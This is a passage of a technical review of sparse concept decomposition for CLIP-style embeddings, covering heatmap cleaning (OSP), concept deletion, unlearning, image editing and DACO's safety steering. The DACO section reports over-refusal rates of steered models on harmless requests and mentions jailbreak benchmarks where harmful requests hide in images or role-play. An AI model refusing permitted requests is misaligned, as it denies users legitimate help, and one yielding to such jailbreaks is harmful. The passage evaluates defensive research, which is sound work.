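The results on PartImageNet++, a dataset with outlines of object parts such as those of a hare or a timber wolf, are more favourable. Here OSP used at most four distractors per category, based on the dataset's division into parts. Bilgiç and colleagues applied it to LeGrad and to CHILI, a method that separates concepts in the image embedding:

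| Method | mIoU | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 48.30 | 76.55 | 80.30 |
| LeGrad with OSP | 52.09 | 88.37 | 82.56 |
| CHILI | 43.42 | 82.79 | 83.96 |
| CHILI with OSP | 51.10 | 86.32 | 92.65 |

CHILI's mAP rose by 8.7 points from a strong baseline, so OSP's benefit isn't limited to methods that were near chance. This setting may suit OSP best. If the distractors for one part of a hare are its other parts, they appear in the same photograph, and their names probably have a lot in common with the query. The table shows better localisation, but it doesn't include absent parts, so it doesn't test whether OSP reduces hallucination.

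### Do the new heatmaps still explain the model?

A heatmap can match an object's outline and still explain the model's score poorly. If CLIP gives a dog a high score for "cat" because the two embeddings overlap, then a heatmap that highlights the dog correctly explains that score. Cleaning the query changes the score, so the new heatmap might no longer explain the original score.

Bilgiç and colleagues tested this on CLIP by changing the images. In the insertion test, they started with a blurred photograph and restored its pixels from the hottest to the coldest. In the deletion test, they blurred the original photograph's pixels in the same order. If the heatmap ranks the most important pixels first, the model's score rises quickly in the first test and falls quickly in the second. The images were always scored against the original query, so OSP affected only the order of the pixels.

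The difference between the average scores in the two tests summarises the result, and a random order would give a difference of about zero:

| Method | Original query | Cleaned query |
|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 6.60 | 6.59 |
| CheferCAM | 5.22 | 5.68 |
| GradCAM | 3.96 | 5.08 |
| AttentionCAM | 0.59 | 2.60 |

Cleaning the query therefore made the heatmaps better explanations of the original score for three of the four methods, and no worse for the fourth. As with AUROC, the weakest method improved most but remained well behind LeGrad.

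They also tried OSP on the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The gains were very small, with AUROC rising from 73.72 to 73.91 and mIoU for present objects from 57.52 to 57.90. LLaVA-1.5 uses an unmodified CLIP image encoder, so the result is best read as a test on a larger version of CLIP. The experiment didn't involve LLaVA's language model, so it didn't test whether LLaVA's answers mention absent objects.

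### The user study

Two hundred people from 21 countries took part in a test of whether OSP makes heatmaps easier to read. The researchers chose 50 photographs, each showing at least two objects, from MS COCO and Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph, they made heatmaps for two objects that were in it and one that was not, using all five methods with and without OSP, for a total of 1,500 heatmaps.

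Each participant saw 31 heatmaps, one of which was an attention check, without knowing the queries behind them. They chose which of the two objects the model was focusing on, or "none of them", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then learned the right answer and rated how well the heatmap conveyed it.

OSP improved accuracy, confidence and the final rating (p < 0.001 for each). The test statistics for accuracy imply that using OSP explained a little under half as much variation as the choice of heatmap method. These results are probably the best evidence that OSP helps in practice, because they don't depend on a cut-off or on how AUROC combines two heatmaps.

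However, OSP had an advantage here that it lacks in the main experiment, because the distractor lists contained only the two objects in the photograph and the absent one. For the query "sheep" on a picture of a horse and a dog, OSP could remove exactly "horse" and "dog". That is reasonable when someone already knows what is in the picture and wants to check the model. An automated system would first have to identify the objects, and the study doesn't show how well people would do with heatmaps based on a general list.

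### The missing comparisons

These experiments compare OSP only with the original query, not with a simpler way of cleaning it, so they can't show whether the improvement depends on choosing suitable distractors.

Mean-centring is the most obvious alternative. It takes one subtraction, needs no distractors, and is already used for similar purposes. *Hide and Seek* applies it before searching for images that match a concept, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* subtracts an average computed over the 13,000 most frequent words in MS COCO captions.

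There is a good reason to expect similar results from mean-centring and OSP. Suppose again that names overlap only through a common component, which makes up 60% of their squared length. Mean-centring removes it completely. If OSP removes n distractors, the cosine between its cleaned query and the mean-centred one is

√( (0.4 + 0.6n) / (1 + 0.6n) )

This is 0.79 for one distractor, 0.92 for five and 0.98 for 27, the number used for LeGrad on CLIP. With a long list of unrelated words, OSP would therefore produce almost the same query as mean-centring. But real distractors share specific features with the query, and only an experiment can show how much removing those features adds.

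The weak correlation between the overlap of two names and the amount of false heat doesn't settle the question either, because a component that all names share contributes about equally to every pair. Such a component could cause much of the false heat without producing any correlation.

The closest existing evidence is from Li and colleagues, whose method subtracts a weighted average over all labels. On Pascal Context, a dataset that also labels backgrounds, this step raised the mIoU of CLIP's heatmaps from 43.47 to 46.28. This 2.8-point gain is similar to OSP's average gain of 3.4 on ImageNet-Segmentation, though the datasets and heatmap methods differ too much for a proper comparison. Their change to the image encoder's attention had already raised mIoU from 15.76 to 43.47, a gain about ten times as large. For a single query with no list of labels, they subtract the features of an empty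 string instead, which would be an even simpler control for OSP. Bilgiç and colleagues neither cite this work nor compare OSP with it.

Projecting out a single distractor would test whether OSP needs a sparse decomposition at all. If removing only "dog" from "cat" works as well on photographs of dogs as removing 27 atoms, a user who knows what is in the picture doesn't need OMP. The experiment on the number of atoms started at three, so it doesn't answer this question.

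A third useful control would give each class the distractors written for another class. If "cat" did just as well with the list for "teapot", the meaning of the distractors would not matter. All three controls would be most informative on related pairs such as "cat" and "dog", because mean-centring and unrelated distractors should leave most of what is specific to cats and dogs in the query. A clear advantage for OSP on those pairs would be good evidence for its explanation of false heatmaps.

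No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The first author, Bilgiç, lists the paper under the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision and lists no follow-up. The code is public, and each of these controls would require changing only the vector given to the heatmap method.

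## Can the same decomposition remove concepts from image embeddings, edited pictures and model answers?

OSP removes unwanted concepts from a text query and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Four other systems apply sparse codes to different vectors. SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues developed to explain CLIP, can also delete a concept from an image's embedding. *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses similar codes to retrain CLIP's image encoder so that it stops recognising a chosen concept. *Concept Lancet* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to replace or remove a concept in an existing picture. DACO, the method in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, makes a language model's answers to pictures and text safer.

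Concept Lancet is the only one that edits a text embedding, and it does so in just one of its two versions:

| System | What it edits | Where the atoms come from | What happens to the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | Image embeddings | Text embeddings of words and short phrases | Discarded |
| ICED | The weights of the image encoder | Text embeddings of words and short phrases | Left out of the embedding that the encoder learns to imitate |
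| Concept Lancet | A text embedding, or the generator's noise prediction | Averaged text embeddings, or noise predictions based on them | Kept |
| DACO | A language model's activations | The model's own activations for captioned images, refined by training | Kept |

### SpLiCE: deleting a concept from an image embedding

SpLiCE centres an image's embedding and finds a non-negative Lasso code for it over the centred embeddings of 15,000 words and two-word phrases. To delete a concept, a user sets its weight to zero and rebuilds the embedding from the remaining atoms:

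x̂ = Σ w_j d_j + μ, scaled to length one

Here μ is the mean image embedding. Adding it back returns the result to the region where CLIP's image embeddings lie, so the user can compare it with ordinary text queries. The text embeddings only supply the atoms, and the queries don't change. Bhalla and colleagues also decomposed μ itself to check that centring doesn't discard content. Its main concepts were "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", which describe photographs in general more than the content of any one image.

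They tested the edit on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They deleted "glasses" and "eyewear", then classified the portraits by glasses and by gender. In the first three rows of the table, the classifier compares each embedding with text labels. The last two rows use a linear classifier trained on the sparse codes, before and after removing its weights for the deleted concepts.

| | Gender accuracy | Glasses accuracy |
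|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP embedding | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Rebuilt embedding | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Rebuilt without glasses | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Trained classifier | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Trained classifier without glasses | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Deleting the glasses concept lowered accuracy by 19 points on glasses and one point on gender. The edit was selective, but the test was easy because glasses and gender have little meaning in common. Testing "moustache" or "hat" would have better shown how the edit affects closely related concepts.

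The edit also seems to leave some information about glasses behind. If half the portraits showed glasses, guessing would score 0.5, so 0.69 would be well above chance. Information can remain because the rebuilt vector's score for "glasses" is a weighted sum of the cosines between "glasses" and the remaining atoms, and an atom such as "sunglasses" or "librarian" would contribute to it.

A second test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most landbirds appear in front of land, so a classifier can learn to identify birds by their background. Bhalla and colleagues deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while accuracy on landbirds in front of land fell from 0.98 to 0.97, leaving a gap of 37 percentage points. The deleted terms mainly describe woodland, so other signs of land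 may have survived, or the classifier may rely on something that no atom represents.

### Why a poor copy can still classify well

Rebuilt embeddings classify images almost as well as the originals, despite their low cosine similarity to them, because classification depends only on the order of the image embedding's inner products with the class-name embeddings. Removing a component that has the same inner product with every class-name embedding, whether zero or not, doesn't change that order.

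Suppose an image embedding of length 1 is the sum of a nameable part of length 0.5 and a remainder of length 0.87 that is perpendicular to the embedding of every class name. If SpLiCE recovers the nameable part exactly and drops the remainder, the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the original. But the predicted class stays the same, because all the class scores change by the same factor.

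The Lasso's residual has the same inner product with every atom in the code, so discarding it lowers all their scores by the same amount and can't change their order. This holds for the centred vectors, but adding the image mean back can still shift scores a little. The order of concepts outside the code can change, because their inner products with the residual vary.

Random atoms can match the original embeddings as closely as concept names do in cosine similarity, because cosine similarity weights every direction equally. With a random dictionary, reproducing the lighting in a picture can raise the score as much as reproducing the dog. Concept names can reproduce only the parts of an embedding that lie along their own directions, which are the ones a text query is sensitive to.

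The loss varies by dataset. With codes of 20 to 35 atoms, accuracy stayed at 0.96 on STL-10, a set of ten everyday classes, and fell from 0.67 to 0.66 on the scene collection SUN397 and from 0.92 to 0.83 on Pascal VOC 2007. ImageNet was also difficult because many of its classes are species such as "red-breasted merganser", which a dictionary of one- and two-word concepts can't easily express. Adding the class names as atoms raised accuracy significantly. With 512 atoms per code, as many as the embedding has dimensions, SpLiCE matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of the original embeddings on all three datasets tested.

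A rebuilt embedding is therefore good enough for questions the dictionary can express, but it would be risky to use in a system that relies on the rest of the original vector, such as an image generator.

### ICED: training an encoder to forget

SpLiCE has to edit every embedding as it comes out of the encoder, and anyone with access to the model can skip that step. Machine unlearning aims to change the model itself so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge. ICED does this for CLIP. It starts with a set of images that show the unwanted concept, has ChatGPT list the concepts in them, and decomposes each image's embedding over that list as SpLiCE does. It then fine-tunes the image encoder for five epochs and leaves the text encoder frozen, so the text embeddings used as atoms and later as class labels don't change.

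The fine-tuning minimises a weighted sum of three losses. In each, f is the embedding that the encoder currently gives an image.

The forgetting loss is

cos(ẑ, f − ẑ)

where ẑ is a reconstruction of the image's embedding from its sparse code. Lin and colleagues say that this loss decorrelates the unwanted concept from the rest of the image. The formula does something a little different. If f and ẑ both have length one and their cosine is c, the loss equals

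−√((1 − c) / 2)

This is 0 when f equals ẑ, −0.71 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimising it therefore pushes the image's embedding away from ẑ, even past zero correlation. The text describes ẑ as the reconstruction of the unwanted concept, but the formula uses the whole code. If the formula is taken literally, training on a photograph of a turtle in grass would push the embedding away from "grass" as well as "turtle".

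The second loss counteracts this. It is the squared distance

‖f − z̃‖²

where z̃ is the reconstruction with the weights of the unwanted concept and its synonyms set to zero. (The printed formula, combined with the description of its mask, would keep the unwanted concept and delete the others, but this is presumably a slip.) The encoder thus learns to produce, for a turtle in grass, roughly the embedding that SpLiCE would rebuild after deleting "turtle".

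The third loss is CLIP's usual training loss on images of the concepts to be kept.

An ablation on CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the unwanted concept, shows what each loss contributes. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Losses | Airplane | Other nine classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 54.1 | 66.6 | 53.8 |
| Forgetting | 0.0 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| Forgetting and edited reconstruction | 0.0 | 55.9 | 49.6 |
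| Forgetting and retained images | 0.0 | 70.9 | 41.8 |
| All three | 1.2 | 74.6 | 52.0 |

The forgetting loss alone eliminates airplanes but badly damages performance on other classes. Training on retained images repairs the other CIFAR-10 classes, as expected since it trains on them, but doesn't help on ImageNet. The edited reconstruction recovers most of the lost ImageNet accuracy, even though it uses only pictures of airplanes. This is the paper's best evidence that the sparse decomposition itself is useful.

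### How ICED compares with other unlearning methods

Lin and colleagues tested two unwanted concepts on ImageNet subsets and two on CIFAR-10, each with two versions of CLIP (RN50 and RN101). The strongest of the seven baselines were CLIP-LIP, which changes the last step of the text encoder, and TIFS, which retrains the image encoder without decomposition. The table shows accuracy on the unwanted concept (lower is better) and an average score (higher is better).

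| Concept and model | Accuracy: original | CLIP-LIP | TIFS | ICED | Average score: CLIP-LIP | TIFS | ICED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle, RN50 | 68.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 94.6 |
| Box turtle, RN101 | 80.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| Red fox, RN50 | 48.0 | 33.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 85.9 | 96.0 |
| Red fox, RN101 | 52.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 94.1 | 97.8 |
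| Airplane, RN50 | 54.1 | 67.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 82.1 | 88.8 | 97.4 |
| Airplane, RN101 | 70.6 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 96.8 |
| Truck, RN50 | 84.8 | 77.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 95.4 |
| Truck, RN101 | 81.6 | 35.3 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 94.0 |

ICED has the highest average score in all eight cases and always reduces accuracy on the unwanted concept to 2% or less. CLIP-LIP is much less reliable, but it comes close to ICED in the cases where it does remove the concept. For box turtles on RN101, the two methods differ by less than one point.

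The average score needs careful reading because only one of its seven equally weighted parts measures forgetting. The other six measure how much accuracy remains on other data, each capped at the original level, so a model that forgot nothing would score 6/7, or 85.7. The useful range is therefore quite narrow. TIFS forgets well, but in one case it scores below an unedited CLIP because it loses so much accuracy on other data.

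Comparisons with the weaker baselines are not very informative. One of them only fine-tunes CLIP on the classes to be kept, yet in the box turtle test on RN50 it reduced accuracy on those classes from 48.7% to 0.3%. Training on a class should not make a model unable to recognise it, so the baseline was probably badly configured.

The average also counts a failure to forget as preserved ability. One of the six parts that measure remaining accuracy is the result on STL-10, where airplanes make up a tenth of the test images. A model that recognised no airplanes could score at most 90%. After ICED removed "airplane" from the RN101 version, that model scored 92.85%, so it must still have recognised at least 28% of STL-10's airplanes. If its accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at the original average of about 96%, the figure would be around 60%. Yet it recognised none of the airplanes in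 CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. ICED seems to have removed airplanes only as they look in the images it trained on.

Results for the box turtle and the red fox don't have this problem, since STL-10 has neither class, but those tests also used images from the same source as the training set. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ICED isn't guaranteed to remove all traces of a concept.

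### Concept Lancet: swapping one concept in a picture

Concept Lancet edits pictures with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step. At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove, guided by the embedding of a caption. To edit a photograph, Concept Lancet first runs this process backwards to find noise that would reproduce the photograph, then runs the process forwards with altered guidance.

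A common way to turn a cat into a dog is to add a multiple of the difference between the two concept vectors:

v′ = v + s (d_dog − d_cat)

Many methods use the same strength s for every picture. If s is too small, the animal stays a cat. If it is too large, the rest of the picture changes too. Concept Lancet calculates a strength for each picture from a sparse code:

1. A vision-language model looks at the photograph and its caption and lists the relevant concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sitting".
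2. For each concept, a language model writes about 30 short descriptions. The average of their text embeddings is the concept's atom.
3. The elastic net decomposes the caption's embedding into these atoms and a residual, v = Dw + r.
4. Concept Lancet replaces the "cat" atom with the "dog" atom, keeps all the weights and adds the residual back.

Only one atom changes, so the result simplifies to

v′ = v + w_cat (d_dog − d_cat)

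This is the common method with the weight of "cat" as the strength.

The vector v is much longer than a CLIP embedding because the generator uses a separate vector for each of up to 77 word pieces in the caption, and Concept Lancet joins these into a single vector of 59,136 numbers. In this version, Concept Lancet edits text embeddings and also takes its atoms from them. The photograph affects the weight only through its caption and the list of concepts, so two photographs with the same caption and list would get the same edit, however prominent the cat was in each.

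A second version decomposes the generator's noise prediction, also called the score, which depends on the picture as well as the caption. The atom for "dog" is the noise the model predicts when guided by the averaged embedding of "dog". This version uses text embeddings only to produce the atoms.

To remove a concept, Concept Lancet swaps its atom for a "null" concept, which it derives from empty sentences:

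v′ = v − w_cat d_cat + w_cat d_null

The first two terms are the same as in PaCE's subtraction by coefficient. The extra term probably helps because text embeddings have a large common component, and subtracting "cat" removes some of it. If the embedding of an empty sentence contains little besides this component, adding it restores what the generator normally receives with every caption.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on PIE-Bench, a set of editing tasks, by adding it to two existing editors, P2P-Zero and InfEdit, which otherwise use vector addition. Structure distance and LPIPS both measure how much the picture changed, and lower values are better. Target-concept similarity is the CLIP similarity between the edited region and the requested text, multiplied by 100.

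| Editor | Structure distance | LPIPS | Target-concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2P-Zero | 53.0 | 273.8 | 20.81 |
| P2P-Zero with Concept Lancet | 15.9 | 120.3 | 21.13 |
| InfEdit | 27.2 | 136.6 | 22.04 |
| InfEdit with Concept Lancet, text version | 16.2 | 125.9 | 22.12 |
| InfEdit with Concept Lancet, score version | 14.0 | 110.3 | 22.45 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 11.0 | 114.1 | 22.07 |

On P2P-Zero, the structure distance fell by 70%. An unedited photograph would have a distance of zero, so a low value is only good if the edit also happened. Target-concept similarity rose by 0.3, which suggests that Concept Lancet didn't simply edit less. But that rise is tiny compared with the five to six points by which similarity to "dog" rose when Luo and colleagues used the same system to add "dog" to every picture in the benchmark. The sparse code helps almost entirely by preserving the rest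 of the image.

The last row is a useful comparison because Prompt-to-Prompt uses no concept vectors. It reuses the original picture's attention maps while generating the new one. It preserves structure better than any Concept Lancet version and matches the requested text better than P2P-Zero does, with or without Concept Lancet. P2P-Zero was a weak starting point, and Concept Lancet's gains were smaller on InfEdit, which was already better. However, the score version on InfEdit produced the highest target-concept similarity in the table.

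These figures combine replacing, adding and removing, so they don't show how well removal works on its own. The direct evidence for removal is a handful of example pictures. To remove "fresh" from a lotus, Concept Lancet calculated a strength of 1.16. Luo and colleagues judged that lower strengths under-edited the picture and higher strengths over-edited it.

On P2P-Zero, raising the number of atoms from 5 to 30 reduced LPIPS from 135.6 to 72.9 and left target-concept similarity almost the same (20.83 and 21.14). This matches the geometry, because with few atoms the weight of "cat" includes its overlap with concepts missing from the dictionary, so the edit changes too much. A larger dictionary adds little time, since the decomposition takes 0.15 seconds of the 39 that P2P-Zero needs per picture.

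Luo and colleagues expect this approach to struggle with edits that move an object or change the number of objects. "Three cats" and "two cats" contain the same concept, and no atom in the dictionary represents the position of a table.

### DACO: steering a model's answers

DACO works on multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text and reply in text. These models have a weakness that text-only models lack, because a user can put part of a harmful request into the picture. Like PaCE, DACO edits the activation vectors inside the model.

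The simplest version, which the paper calls MOP, is PaCE with a new dictionary. DACO replaces PaCE's elastic net with a sparse autoencoder, which learns its own atoms:

1. For each of about 15,000 concepts, run the model on 50 captioned images that match the concept and 50 that don't. The difference between the average activations is the concept's vector.
2. Have a larger model rate how desirable and how undesirable each concept is.
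3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, using the concept vectors as its initial atoms.
4. Label the trained atoms. An atom counts as undesirable if its cosine with the average of the most undesirable concept vectors is at least 0.89. Desirable atoms have to meet the same condition for the most desirable concepts.
5. While the model answers, compute the sparse code c of each activation z and edit the activation.

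The fourth step is necessary because training changes the atoms, so one that began as "weapon" may end up representing something else. This step labels atoms only as good or bad, so the edit can't target "weapon" alone unless someone builds a separate group for it.

The edit in the last step is

z′ = z − Σ over undesirable i of c_i a_i + 0.7 · Σ over desirable i of a_i

where a_i is an atom of the autoencoder. The first sum is subtraction by coefficient. The second adds every desirable atom at a fixed strength, whether or not it was in the code. DACO is therefore a combination of concept removal and a constant push towards desirable concepts. It edits five layers in the middle of the model, and only for the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer.

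DACO makes little use of text embeddings. CLIP's embeddings of concept names help find the matching captioned images, but both the atoms and the vectors that DACO edits come from the language model's own activations.

### DACO's safety results and their cost

The tests used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best current models. The safety figures below are averages over two benchmarks of harmful requests, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K, each scored by two automatic judges. MMMU measures general ability with multiple-choice questions about pictures from 30 subjects. All figures are percentages.

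| | Qwen2.5-VL: safety | MMMU | LLaVA-1.6: safety | MMMU | InternVL3.5: safety | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0 | 54.6 | 47.3 | 34.6 | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| Safety prompt | 65.0 | 51.6 | 61.4 | 32.8 | 79.6 | 62.9 |
| Vector addition | 68.9 | 44.1 | 81.9 | 29.2 | 86.1 | 53.2 |
| MOP (elastic net) | 80.0 | 49.6 | 84.8 | 32.6 | 94.6 | 59.5 |
| DACO | 93.0 | 52.1 | 91.1 | 33.1 | 97.8 | 62.0 |

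DACO was the safest method on all three models. It also reduced MMMU accuracy less than MOP and much less than vector addition, though accuracy still fell by 2.5 points on Qwen2.5-VL, 1.5 on LLaVA-1.6 and 4.3 on InternVL3.5. These figures contradict the supplement to *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, which states that DACO matches the unsteered model on MMMU. On MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-VL fell from 68.1 to 65.0. A plain safety prompt reduced general ability about as much as DACO did and gave far less protection.

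Safer models often refuse harmless requests. One benchmark tests this with innocent questions that look dangerous, such as a request for a holiday advertisement with cigarettes in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL refused 9% of them without steering. It refused 11% with DACO and 12% with MOP, the two methods that use sparse codes, compared with 18% with vector addition and 22% with the safety prompt. The small increases with DACO and MOP are among the stronger results for sparse codes.

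The autoencoder also makes the edit much faster. MOP solves an optimisation problem for each activation, which adds 49% to the time per token. The autoencoder computes its code in a single pass through a small network, and DACO adds 15% in total.

It is less clear why DACO outperforms MOP, because the two methods differ in several ways. On JailBreakV-28K with one of the judges, Qwen2.5-VL scored 75.2% with MOP and 84.1% with DACO. An autoencoder that started from ordinary initial atoms instead of the concept vectors scored 82.2%, so the starting atoms explain only about two of the nine points. The rest could come from better atoms or from the constant push towards desirable concepts. Strengthening that push made answers safer but lowered MMMU accuracy. Testing a version of DACO that only subtracts concepts would show how much of the safety comes from removing them.

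The safety scores also don't measure the quality of an answer. In one published example, a user asks for military tactics through a role-play, and DACO's answer opens with a barely coherent sentence, followed by a refusal. Average fluency fell only slightly, from 0.917 to 0.905, so such answers may be uncommon.

To avoid extra time per token, users can build the atoms into the model instead. The supplement describes a fine-tuning method that groups the autoencoder's atoms into 64 clusters and uses the cluster centres as the starting point for a small set of trainable weights. Compared with the usual starting point, this raised safety from 87.2% to 90.8% and MMMU accuracy from 49.9% to 51.9%. Unlike DACO's edit, the change is permanent and does not show which concepts it suppresses in a given answer.

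In one ablation, the concept vectors that DACO uses as atoms came from captions without their images. The safety score with the other judge fell from 90.3% to 84.8%, and MMMU accuracy fell from 52.1% to 49.0%. Atoms learned from text alone still worked, but they were a less accurate description of a model that also processes images.

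## Which concepts should the dictionary contain?

An embedding has no residual of its own, only a residual relative to a dictionary. Take a toy model in which each word is an equal mixture of three perpendicular attributes:

cat = (animal + pet + feline) / √3

dog = (animal + pet + canine) / √3

tiger = (animal + feline + wild) / √3

"Cat" has a cosine of 0.67 with both of the other words. Projecting them out of "cat" gives these residuals, leaving out the factor 1/√3:

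| Removed from "cat" | animal | pet | feline | canine | wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.67 | 0 |
| "tiger" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Removing "dog" from the query for "cat" leaves a residual that mostly means "feline", while removing "tiger" leaves one that mostly means "pet". The cosine between these two residuals is only 0.47, lower than the cosine between the original embeddings of "cat" and "dog".

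An orthogonal projection depends only on the span of the removed atoms. Adding a synonym of a listed distractor therefore changes the projection little, but adding a word for a new attribute can change it a lot. Subtraction by coefficient requires the dictionary to contain the wanted concepts as well as the unwanted ones.

### Word lists and example sentences

The simplest dictionary is a long list of common words. SpLiCE uses 15,000 terms from the captions of LAION, a large collection of web images, and prunes only near-duplicates, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, clustered the LAION terms by their text embeddings and got 120 groups with a median size of about 110. One group of 83 terms includes "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". Setting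 only the weight of "kitchen" to zero leaves the other terms in place, so deleting a concept by name has to cover the whole group.

Peirone and colleagues also tested how far a list can shrink. They started with 2,139 verbs and nouns from video captions and kept adding the word that the words already chosen reproduced worst. They stopped at the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the list's total squared length, which was 343. Their method, GRACE, learns one decomposition for a whole dataset instead of solving a new problem for each embedding. They used its weights to predict which videos people would judge similar:

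| Word list | Number of terms | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| All frequent verbs and nouns | 2,139 | 0.56 |
| Pruned to 90% | 343 | 0.51 |
| Pruned to 50% | 79 | 0.42 |
| Hand-made taxonomy | 700 | 0.51 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 0.52 |

Most of the long list is redundant. The list that GPT-5.4 wrote without seeing any captions did about as well as the taxonomy.

A vocabulary that works for everyday scenes can be a poor choice for a specialised subject. Peirone and colleagues describe GRACE as robust to the choice of vocabulary, and on ImageNet, replacing terms from ImageNet captions with the LAION terms lowered accuracy only from 48.0% to 47.4%. On flower photographs, however, accuracy fell from 32.1% to 25.1%.

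PaCE and Concept Lancet build each atom from about 30 example texts instead of one name. Averaging reduces the effect of any one text's phrasing, and sentences about building sites make it clear which kind of "crane" is meant. But averaged atoms also overlap more than single phrases unless the method subtracts the part common to all texts, as PaCE does. For example, suppose half of the squared length of every sentence embedding is common to all texts, a fifth comes from the concept, and the rest is specific to the sentence. Averaging 30 sentences nearly eliminates the sentence-specific part, which raises the cosine between two unrelated concepts from 0.5 to 0.7.

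### OSP's four lists

A method that removes only distractors can use a much shorter list, written for one query. Bilgiç and colleagues compared four sources of distractors for OSP:

- the other 444 class names in ImageNet-Segmentation;
- the same names plus broader, narrower and sibling terms from WordNet, a database of word relations;
- 40 terms per class from Gemini 3 Flash;
- 40 terms per class from GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model by OpenAI, with the same prompt.

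For MS COCO, they used its 80 class names instead of the ImageNet ones. The table shows the average gain in AUROC, first over all nine combinations of heatmap method and model, and then without AttentionCAM on CLIP, which dominates the averages.

| Distractors | ImageNet, all nine | ImageNet, other eight | COCO, all nine | COCO, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 3.4 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
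| Class names and WordNet | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The lists of distractors written by language models were better on ImageNet, and their lead is much larger when AttentionCAM on CLIP is left out. Plain class names did best on COCO, so language models don't write better distractors in general.

One likely reason for the reversal is the similarity limit, the cosine above which OSP drops a distractor. For class names on ImageNet, the best limit found in tuning was 0.6 or less in eight of the nine combinations, which excludes many of the most closely related classes. On COCO, the best limits were between 0.7 and 0.9, so more related names remained. COCO's 80 names also cover every kind of object its annotators labelled, which makes them unusually good distractors for its photographs.

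Each list had its own tuned settings, so the table doesn't separate the effect of a list from the effect of its settings. The two language models' lists also gave quite different results, although the prompt was the same. GradCAM on CLIP gained 6.4 points with Gemini's terms and 11.2 with GPT-OSS's. With only one set of lists from each model, we can't tell whether GPT-OSS generally produces better terms or the difference is due to chance.

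### Near-synonyms and the similarity limit

OSP's similarity limit is meant to keep out near-synonyms. Removing a distractor with a cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves a residual of length 0.31. Rescaling the residual to unit length then multiplies everything left in it by 3.2, including incidental effects of phrasing.

Cosine similarity can't distinguish a synonym from a related but different concept. "Kitten" and "dog" might be equally close to "cat", but only "dog" is a sensible distractor. No single similarity threshold can exclude every synonym and still include the close distractors.

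The cosine limit removed most of WordNet's synonyms, but Bilgiç and colleagues found that the ones it missed lowered mIoU by 1.33 points on average. That is more than a third of the 3.4 points that the WordNet list otherwise added for objects in the picture. WordNet lists "Canis lupus" as a synonym of "timber wolf", for example, and a Latin name could easily have an embedding far enough from the common name's to pass the filter. Bilgiç and colleagues left synonyms out of the final list. Checking the meaning of each term, by hand or with a language model, would be safer than relying on the cosine.

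### How many atoms to remove

Bilgiç and colleagues varied the number of atoms for one combination, LeGrad on CLIP with Gemini's terms:

| Atoms removed | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in AUROC | 2.04 | 2.54 | 2.47 | 2.28 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

The gain peaks at five atoms and then declines slowly. One would expect this if much of the benefit comes from removing the component common to all texts, since the first few atoms remove most of that component and later ones increasingly remove what is specific to the query.

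Two details don't fit the rest of the paper. The prompt specifies exactly 40 terms per class, so it isn't clear where 60 or 80 atoms came from. The table also implies that the 27 atoms in the main experiment should give a gain of about 2.1, twice what the paper reports for that experiment. The number of atoms therefore can't explain the weaker result, though the similarity limit of 0.6 might.

### Broader and narrower terms

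The language models are prompted to list 15 things that look like the wanted object, 15 that often appear in the same photograph, and 10 related terms, five of them broader categories and five narrower types. For "cat", the related terms might include "mammal" and "tabby". Treating a tabby as a distractor for "cat" is odd, because a tabby is a cat.

A geometric condition from Nguyen and colleagues helps to show what happens. In their ideal hierarchy, the difference between a narrower concept and its parent is perpendicular to the parent:

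(cat − mammal) · mammal = 0

Projecting "mammal" out of "cat" then leaves exactly cat − mammal, which is what distinguishes cats from other mammals. That is a reasonable query for telling a cat from a dog.

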